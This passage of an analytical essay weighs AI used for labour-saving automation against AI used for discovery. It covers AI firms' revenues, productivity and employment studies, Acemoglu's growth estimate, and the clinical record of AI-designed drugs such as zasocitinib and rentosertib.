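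Society also prefers quick results, so even an ideal planner would run fewer slow trials. Budish and colleagues therefore compared privately and publicly funded trials. Long waits for results reduced both, but reduced private trials significantly more. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer had relied either on early signs of success or on publicly funded trials.

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" estimates that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because companies invest less in drugs that take longer to bring to market. At $100,000 a year, that loss is worth $89 billion. The paper can't separate how much of it comes from patent time used up during trials and how much from managers who favour short-term returns. The ASCO Post reported that Heidi Williams, one of the economists who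 wrote the paper, said the finding doesn't mean companies are doing anything wrong, given the incentives they face.

Data in *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* seem to contradict this. Drug companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and patients often live a long time with three of those. But these are among the most common cancers, so a large market may make up for a long wait. Budish and colleagues made a rough adjustment for market size, and the pattern they found hardly changed.

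The cancer study is strong evidence that companies neglect slow medical research. AI alone doesn't solve this problem, because designing drugs faster doesn't shorten the trials. But the study doesn't show that companies neglect discovery in general. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* reports 4,006 randomized trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all drug trials, which suggests that high returns may have drawn too much money into cancer drugs.

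### Where the money goes

The best current figures on what customers pay for come from Anthropic's share filing. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 79 percent of it came from customers who pay by use, by Sacra's count. Most of the growth came from businesses that wanted Claude to write code, and a cybersecurity model has added to it more recently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic and OpenAI together were selling at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026).

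These figures do not separate discovery from cost-cutting, because a bank that needs fewer programmers and a laboratory that writes its own analysis software both count as coding customers. Anthropic does not report revenue from science separately, but Sacra concludes that the company has not yet established a commercially significant business in science.

Developers may build labour-saving products partly because of how they charge. Most of Anthropic's income depends on the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that its models read and write. In September it reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological data, which helped to identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. At $50 per million tokens, the highest price that Sacra lists for Claude, that search would have cost an outside customer $10,500. *Claude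 Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business customers who don't use Claude for coding spend on average just under $75 a month per person. A firm with 1,000 such employees would pay almost $75,000 every month. If the enzyme turned out to be very valuable, a developer paid by the token would earn nothing extra unless it owned a share of the discovery.

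Developers have started to aim AI at medical discovery. In April 2026 Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company that builds AI for choosing and designing drugs, according to R&D World. Isomorphic Labs recently raised $2.1 billion and works with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* that Lilly and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, are building a $1 billion drug-discovery laboratory in San Francisco.

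These sums are large for biology but small for AI. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. The table shows how long spending at that rate would take to match each science investment.

| Investment in science | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs' funding round | $2.1 billion | 20 days |
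| Nvidia and Lilly's laboratory | $1 billion | 9 days |
| Coefficient Bio | $400 million | 4 days |
| Credits for Claude Science projects, at most | $1.5 million | 20 minutes |

The comparison is rough because some of Anthropic's computing already goes to scientists, and training general models helps them too. It still suggests that AI companies spend far less on projects aimed at discovery than on general models whose main customers are businesses.

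The credits in the last row are for Claude Science, an app that Anthropic released in June 2026. It connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and runs analyses on a laboratory's own computers. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) offered up to $30,000 in credits each to as many as 50 projects. The company later offered up to $50,000 each to researchers working on rare genetic diseases.

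Even the science products sell mainly by saving time. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at Seattle's Allen Institute, used Claude Science to produce about ten long research reviews, each of which might once have taken his team two years. An epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said it did his genetic analyses in about a tenth of the time. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) described Anthropic's approach as a bet on the unglamorous work between discoveries. According to Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences, aiming to push AI into biotech*, Sanofi and AbbVie, like Novo Nordisk, reported big savings on trial paperwork with an earlier version of Anthropic's science service.

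The commercial incentive to save labour also shapes the tools that developers build for science. A laboratory can see at once that an analysis took a day instead of ten, but it may not know for years whether the analysis led to anything useful.

### Why AI companies are moving into health

AI companies have put more money and publicity into medicine during 2026. One explanation is that medicine has become a better business. Lloyd Price of Nelson Advisors, which advises on mergers of digital health companies, told Bettelheim that the life sciences give AI developers another source of revenue. Developers need one because customers can switch to cheaper models. Sacra reports that price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A drug company that depends on a model for its research might be a more loyal customer, and a share in a successful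 drug would be worth far more than the tokens used to develop it.

The other explanation is that AI companies want to repair their image before they sell shares to the public. Many Americans object to new data centres and fear that AI will raise their electricity bills and take their jobs. Price also called the move "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". According to Bettelheim, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August that Anthropic was talking about health and biology to reassure investors before its share sale.

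The timing fits the first explanation better. Anthropic began working in the life sciences in autumn 2025, well before its confidential June 2026 filing to sell shares, and Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021. Four hundred million dollars would also be a lot to spend on good publicity. But the promises grew much louder as the sale approached, as in Amodei's November video.

The two motives can also work together. If an AI company needs public goodwill to build data centres, a real cure would be worth money to it even if the drug made none. That gives the company a reason to do good science, but also to choose diseases that make good stories and to announce results early.

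Anthropic's own drug programme is the hardest case to explain by profit alone, because it targets neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says the programme fits its mission and that doing the work itself will teach it to build better tools for the rest of the industry. The second reason is commercial, since drug companies would pay for those tools.

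Anthropic's legal form also gives it some freedom to lose money on such work. As a public benefit corporation, it must under Delaware law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its founders and an independent trust control most of the votes, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), so ordinary shareholders couldn't easily force it to stop.

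But the programme covers only the early stage of drug development, before anyone tests a drug on people. That stage is much cheaper than the trials that follow. If Anthropic finds a promising drug for one of these diseases, someone will still have to pay for years of trials, and drug companies have already decided they can't make money from such a drug.

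## What has AI returned when used to save labour?

AI makes many individual tasks much faster, but most firms that use it report no gain in productivity so far. US output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but economists can't yet tell how much of that is due to AI. A discovery-first policy might hold back labour-saving tools, and the cost of doing so depends on how much those tools raise productivity.

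### Single tasks

Economists know most about using AI to save labour in customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers at a large software firm, which gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies in customer chats. The firm introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers still waiting for it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reports that workers with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues an hour on average, and novices 34 percent more. The version of the study published in 2025 puts the average at 15 percent. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) adds that fewer workers quit and that the most skilled gained little. The assistant probably passed on the habits of the best workers, who therefore had less to learn from it.

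A 15 percent gain means that each issue takes 13 percent less working time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). A firm with 600 support workers could resolve the same number of issues with 522, or keep all 600 and resolve more. The gain was mainly in speed. In a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little on average (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). The experiment also suggests that an assistant can disrupt how the best workers do their job.

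Alibaba later let an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, answer customers while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the trial, which ran for 17 days in August 2024 and assigned workers to the system at random. The company paid them by the number of chats, including those the AI handled, so workers shared in the saving. It gave the system to all workers the day after the trial ended, so nobody could compare the two groups over a longer period.

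Trials with programmers have produced very different results. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reviews one that covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. AI made them 26 percent more productive on average, but most of the gain went to junior developers. In another trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects were 19 percent slower with AI, though they believed they were faster. They used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now. Their mistake about their own speed is still a reason to doubt the many surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

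*CoworkerBench* (2026) compared people who had AI help with AI working alone. Both did the same simulated office job, with the same inbox, documents and deadlines, and were graded against the same checks. People who had an assistant built on OpenAI's Astra 6 did worse than the best models working alone. The test was somewhat unfair to the people, since their assistant couldn't open spreadsheets or documents. But if a model can do a whole task as well as a person with an assistant, a firm might save most of the time the task takes, far more than 13 percent.

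### Firms and their workers

If AI speeds up tasks, the effects should eventually appear in pay, hours or staff numbers. The most careful search for such effects is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI should affect early, including customer support, accounting and software development.

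The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. If chatbot users earned 10 percent more than similar non-users before ChatGPT and still earned 10 percent more two years later, the method would attribute none of that gap to chatbots. The estimated effect on earnings and on hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for people who said they saved a lot of time.

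About 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. In workplaces that took at least one of these steps, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. Some users also moved to better jobs, and the earnings of those who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few users switched to raise average earnings, and people who were about to move up anyway may have been keener to try chatbots.

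Employers may have gained from AI despite the Danish findings. An accountant who saves an hour and does more accounts for the same pay makes the employer better off. But Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether sales or profits rose, because their financial records for firms stopped in 2022. Their pay data end in December 2024, before AI agents were common in offices.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result a year later, in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on the number of employees.

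Light use may explain part of this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week and gets twice as much done during those 1.5 hours produces about 4 percent more.

The same executives expect more from the next three years. On average they forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. US employees, however, expect AI to add jobs at their firms. Neither forecast includes jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

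*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, also found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. Large companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while small ones expected to grow slightly. Routine clerical jobs were declining, and demand for skilled technical workers was rising relative to other jobs.

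The most worrying evidence is about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread job losses in records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six US workers. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI could do or speed up, has fallen behind that of their peers in other jobs. The gap had widened to 19 percent by mid-2026, largely because firms hired fewer beginners.

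That result is a correlation, as Bharat Chandar, one of the three, stressed in a July 2026 presentation, *AI and Labor Market Trends*. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall among young Danes, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. That is strong evidence against the explanation that firms replaced beginners with chatbots, at least in Denmark up to 2024, but it doesn't rule out that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the payroll researchers work, also lists one study that found rising employment in exposed industries and another that found part of the fall in hiring may have begun before ChatGPT.

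### The national figures

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that US output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. It has since revised the figure to 2.4 percent. According to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, so the current rate is more a return to normal than a boom.

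AI can't explain all of the improvement, since the current period began three years before ChatGPT. The figures also don't suggest that AI has made every industry more efficient. Output per hour fell 0.1 percent from a year before in manufacturing but rose 5.0 percent in corporations outside finance. AI could account for some of that rise.

Workers' share of income has meanwhile fallen to a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all US income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.7 percent.

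AI did not start the fall in US workers' share of national income, most of which came before ChatGPT. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the business-sector share at 66.2 percent in 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least nine of the 13.5 points lost since 1960 had gone by then. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may still be speeding up the fall, since automation lowers workers' share of income in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory.

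### Call centres

If AI is replacing workers anywhere, call centres should be among the first places to show it. In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* shows year-on-year falls in each of the last eight quarters, the latest being the steepest, after 62 quarters without one. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

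Most people who leave don't move up. Only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs in the middle-income countries reach technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, seems to be an exception. Its contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million people, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) by J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines. The decline Revelio found began in rich countries, so some of their work may have moved to Manila. AI could even help it move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour between countries more easily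 when software removes the language barrier.

The Philippine figures come from the industry's own association and cover 2025, before the steepest fall in Revelio's data. Punongbayan also warns that growth doesn't prove AI has displaced nobody, because hiring might have been faster without it. A firm that needed 1,000 more workers but hired only 600 because of AI would still count as growing. The call-centre figures are therefore better evidence that AI has reduced employment worldwide than that it has spared the Philippines.

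### So-so automation

Whether automation is worth the lost jobs depends on how much it saves. So-so automation saves very little. The standard example is the supermarket self-checkout, which eliminates the cashier's job but leaves most of the work for the customer to do unpaid.

Suppose a supermarket chain pays 1,000 cashiers $30,000 a year each, $30 million in total. It replaces them with self-checkouts that cost $28.5 million a year to buy, run and watch over, and saves $1.5 million. If the chain lowers its prices by that amount and shoppers spend the money elsewhere, that spending could pay for 50 new jobs at the same wage. If the machines cost only $6 million a year, the saving would be $24 million, enough to pay for 800 new jobs. (This calculation leaves out the people who build the machines.) The chain dismisses 1,000 cashiers in both cases, but the economy gains 16 times as much in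 the second.

The smaller saving, $1.5 million, may not be real. If shoppers spend an extra 100,000 hours a year scanning their own groceries and value their time at $15 an hour, they lose the same amount. National statistics don't count their time. A chatbot that makes customers explain a problem three times also takes up time that the statistics miss.

Customer service chatbots might be much better than self-checkouts. The head of TaskUs, a large call-centre operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. TP, another big operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. These are hopes and targets, and both companies want clients and investors to think well of their plans. If AI halved the cost of support without making service worse, hardly anyone could call the technology so-so.

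### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's forecast for the whole economy, which critics of AI hype often quote, follows from a short calculation. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. It holds that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper,

gain in TFP = share of GDP that comes from those tasks × average cost saving on them

For the first factor, Acemoglu starts from a 2023 study that found AI could affect about 20 percent of US job tasks. Another study suggests that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of the economy.

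For the second factor he averages the 14 percent gain in the customer support study and the 40 percent cut in the time people needed for writing tasks in an experiment with ChatGPT. This gives a saving of 27 percent of labour cost. Labour is 57 percent of the cost of production in this version of the calculation, so total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4 percent.

The gain in TFP is then 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.71 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. In the version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu lowers this to less than 0.55 percent because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper production attracts investment, so his ceiling for GDP is 0.90 percent. MIT's *What do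 we know about the economics of AI?* gives a later range of 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

Several of these inputs are now too low because models have improved. The 23 percent is the weakest, because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm had to pay for a custom system for each task. A firm can apply one general-purpose model to thousands of tasks with much less preparation. The 27 percent comes from experiments with early chatbots that helped people work, and the best models now do better alone in *CoworkerBench* than people do with an assistant. The 20 percent is researchers' 2023 estimate of what a language model could speed up, made before models could operate office software by themselves. The discount for hard tasks also looks too large, since models now handle much work that depends on context.

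The table raises one input at a time and leaves out the discount for hard tasks.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed (%) | Share of those worth automating (%) | Labour cost saved (%) | TFP gain over ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20 | 23 | 27 | 0.7 |
| More tasks worth automating | 20 | 50 | 27 | 1.5 |
| Larger saving on each task as well | 20 | 50 | 50 | 2.9 |
| More tasks exposed as well | 40 | 50 | 50 | 5.7 |

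The last row is eight times Acemoglu's result, or nearly 0.6 percent a year. The higher inputs are guesses, but they aren't extreme. Saving half the labour cost lowers total cost by 28.5 percent, which is close to the bottom of the range TaskUs's chief executive expects. The forecasts Yotzov and colleagues collected, 1.4 percent over three years, come to about 0.5 percent a year, though they measure sales per employee, not TFP. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs went much higher in 2023, estimating that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour.

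The result depends heavily on how analysts define an exposed task. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. The theorem is most accurate for small changes. When the savings are large, the tasks that AI can't speed up limit the total, so 5.7 percent is probably too high for those inputs.

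*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The criticism is fair if his paper is read as a forecast, but it matters less for comparing cost-cutting with discovery, because an estimate that leaves out faster science is close to what cost-cutting alone would return.

Even Acemoglu's low estimate of 0.55 percent would be worth about $165 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Once the whole gain had arrived, five or six years of it would equal the value Murphy and Topel put on a permanent 1 percent cut in cancer deaths ($500 billion, before adjusting for inflation since 2004). The gain in the table's last row would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year. If something like that is achievable, a policy that delayed office automation for the sake of science would need to produce enormously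 valuable discoveries to break even.

### The case for cheaper work

Cheaper work helps people most when it lowers prices. Suppose a phone company has ten million customers who each pay $600 a year, and it spends 5 percent of its revenue on customer support. If AI halves that cost and competition forces the company to pass on the saving, each customer pays $15 less a year. Few customers would notice, although together they would save $150 million a year, while the people who lose their jobs would notice at once. Public debate about automation therefore easily gives too much weight to the losses, and a fair comparison has to add up the small gains too.

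Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.8 percent at US corporations outside finance, while profit per unit rose by 18.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. So shareholders seem to have received most of the gain so far. One year of data can't settle whether companies pass on their savings to customers, because competitors need time to undercut each other and the figures include companies that sell AI equipment at a large profit.

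AI can also do work that employers can't find anyone to do. If a hospital needs 20 medical secretaries but can recruit only 16, and software makes each of them 25 percent more productive, the 16 can do the work of 20 and nobody loses a job. A shortage normally raises wages until more people apply, so some of the saving comes from pay rises the secretaries would otherwise have received. But in an ageing country with fewer workers each year, higher wages for secretaries would mostly draw people away from other jobs that also need them.

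The strongest argument for cheap automation may be that it extends services to people who had none. Software that reads an official letter aloud in a migrant's own language could be very valuable even if it adds almost nothing to GDP. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5 percent, according to Fortune. Hardly any small seller would have paid a translator for a $20 item, so the software made sales possible without taking much work from translators. More capable AI has taken more of their work. A study cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent, depending on the task, and raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24 percent.

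### What nobody can measure yet

AI's productivity gains may not yet appear in national statistics because firms are still preparing for them. When a company adopts AI, it pays people to clean up data, train staff and redesign jobs. Those hours count as labour now, but the extra output comes later, so measured productivity can stay flat or fall before rising quickly. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Computers followed a similar path, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. However, a technology that never produced large gains would look the same in the statistics in its early years.

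The value of free or improved services is also hard to measure. If a chatbot answers questions at night that a phone line answered only in office hours, customers are better off, but GDP may not change. Productivity statistics may also show a gain when a chatbot answers faster, even if its answers are wrong.

There is very little direct evidence on prices. Economists can see what a company charges and whether it uses AI, but they rarely know what it would have charged without AI. Evidence on jobs has a similar gap, because nobody observes the people firms would otherwise have hired. Denmark may be the best place to make progress, since its statisticians can already link workers' chatbot use to their employers. Company accounts for 2023 and later would let Humlum and Vestergaard compare the sales and profits of firms that adopted AI with those of firms that didn't.

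## What has AI returned in drug discovery and medicine?

AI has shortened the early stages of drug development, and several drugs designed with its help are now in late trials. It has not yet clearly raised the share of drugs that work in patients, which matters more than speed. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

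### From target to approval

Drug developers first look for a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses the HIV drug saquinavir as an example. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to copy itself, and researchers found that virus particles without a working protease weren't infectious. In 1989 biologists published the enzyme's three-dimensional shape, which showed chemists a pocket that a molecule could block. Once there is a target, chemists test many molecules against it and adjust the best ones. Animal tests then show how a body absorbs and breaks down the drug and whether it is toxic. Trials on people begin only after these tests.

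AI can help with all of these steps. Models search genetic data for targets, predict the shapes of proteins and propose molecules that should fit them. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Claude ran protein-design programs for one to two days at a time. An outside laboratory made and tested 1,320 of its designs, and 354 stuck to their targets. Claude found at least one such protein for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. But a protein that sticks to its target in a test tube may still fail as a drug, because it may never reach the target inside the body or may stick to something else as well.

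The table shows what usually happens next. The trial figures are the FDA's, as cited by AIAIAI.FYI, and the first row comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of clinical failures.

| Stage | People tested | Usual length | Share that move on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and animal tests | None | 3 to 6 years | – |
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70 |
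| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33 |
| Phase 3: is it better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 |

After phase 3 the company applies for approval. Given the three pass rates, about 6 percent of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. DeepTech cites a higher estimate of 10 percent, and adds that 40 to 50 percent of failures happen because the drug doesn't work well enough and about 30 percent because it is too toxic.

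Developing a drug can cost up to $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Cancer drugs are harder to develop than most. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for their three trial phases alone, including the cost of failures, and a less than 5 percent chance of getting through them.

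### Faster discovery or fewer failures

AI could help by halving the time before trials or by making fewer drugs fail in phase 2. Suppose companies worldwide start work each year on 100 drugs that will reach trials. Each drug takes 4.5 years to reach trials and spends another 7.5 years in trials and review, for the total of twelve years that Vas Narasimhan of Novartis gives. Of the 100, 70 pass phase 1 and 23 pass phase 2. At a phase 3 pass rate of 27.5 percent, about 6.4 reach patients.

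If AI halves the time before trials, the first drugs arrive 2.25 years sooner, but patients then get the same 6.4 new drugs a year as before. If AI instead raises the phase 2 pass rate from 33 to 50 percent, the first drugs still take twelve years, but 35 drugs reach phase 3 and 9.6 reach patients each year.

| Effect of AI | First drugs arrive (year) | New drugs a year | Total after 20 years | Total after 30 years |
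|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.4 | 51 | 114 |
| Half the time before trials | 9.75 | 6.4 | 65 | 129 |
| Phase 2 pass rate of 50 percent | 12 | 9.6 | 77 | 173 |
| Both | 9.75 | 9.6 | 99 | 195 |

Faster discovery is ahead until year 16. From then on the higher pass rate wins by more every year.

Faster discovery could also let the same chemists start work on more drugs. If they sent 150 a year into trials instead of 100, patients would get about 9.5 new drugs a year, almost as many as with the better pass rate. But companies would have to run 50 more phase 1 trials and 35 more phase 2 trials every year, and find the patients for them.

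### Drugs in trials

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval than any other drug that people call AI-discovered. It blocks the protein TYK2. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda now owns it. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on a placebo. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

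People disagree about whether AI discovered zasocitinib, even within the companies involved. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. IntuitionLabs, which sells software to drug companies, traces the drug to physics-based modelling that began around 2016. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. But Graham Heap, a vice president at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI had let researchers design and screen far more compounds. Nimbus describes its strategy in LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) as combining other people's best tools instead of inventing its own.

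Approval of zasocitinib in March would be poor evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease, because scientists already knew that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a TYK2 blocker, Sotyktu, since 2022. Approval would be better evidence that computers help chemists design good molecules. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu.

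Rentosertib is a better test of AI because its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI both found its target and designed the molecule. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico's two patents on it name only people as inventors, but this is weak evidence about what the AI did because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, US law allows only people to be inventors.

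In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose of the drug and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The patients were split among several groups, and 16 dropped out. The researchers called the result encouraging and said it needed more study. In September 2026 the first patient received the drug in a phase 3 trial, which will compare it with a placebo in about 320 patients for a year.

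Rentosertib's history matches the arithmetic above. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a finished molecule, which usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Phase 1 began in 2021, and the main phase 3 results should arrive in October 2029. AI therefore saved about three years before trials that should take about eight.

A third drug, Generate Biomedicines' GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would need only every six months. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. It is running two phase 3 trials of 786 people each and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029.

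Other AI drugs have failed:

- Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, reported that REC-994 had limited effect, and this contributed to a restructuring of its drug programmes.
- Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get beyond an early trial.
- BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its main drug didn't work.
- Exscientia gave up a cancer programme after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type don't do much.

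These failures don't show that AI is bad at finding drugs, since about nineteen in twenty drugs fail in trials anyway. Pass rates across many drugs are more informative.

Jayatunga and colleagues calculated the first clinical success rates for AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They found that 80 to 90 percent of the drugs from companies founded on AI passed phase 1. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, a 2026 review, that meant 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry in the past. In phase 2, about 40 percent of the AI drugs passed, which is normal for the industry.

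*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another review, attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps the patient. That depends on the biology of the disease, which a well-designed molecule can't change.

The phase 1 advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Twenty-one of 24 drugs passed, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 69 to 96 percent. That range is above the historical 40 to 65 percent, but it includes the FDA's phase 1 figure of 70 percent. Andreas Bender and colleagues object that AI companies mostly choose well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whether or not AI designs the drug. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence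 in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results come from the companies themselves, which also decide what counts as AI-discovered.

A phase 1 advantage would still be worth having. In the example above, raising the phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 87.5 percent would increase the number of new drugs from 6.4 to 7.9 a year, if the later pass rates stayed the same.

Nobody can yet say whether AI improves results in the later phases of clinical trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that 117 drugs had entered trials with some help from AI. Sixty had completed phase 1, and only eight had got further. With so few, a couple more successes or failures would change the pass rate a lot. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, concludes that AI drugs have so far moved through trials at about the same rate as others.

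### A cancer vaccine and hospital software

The largest successful trial of a treatment that depends on machine learning tested a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck. In August 2026 the companies announced that it had met its main goal in phase 3. The trial included 1,137 people with melanoma, a skin cancer, whose tumours had been completely removed by surgery but who had a high risk of relapse. Compared with patients who received only Keytruda, an existing cancer drug, those who also received the vaccine went longer before the cancer came back and before it spread to distant parts of the body. The announcement didn't say how much longer, and the companies don't yet know whether the vaccine helps patients live longer.

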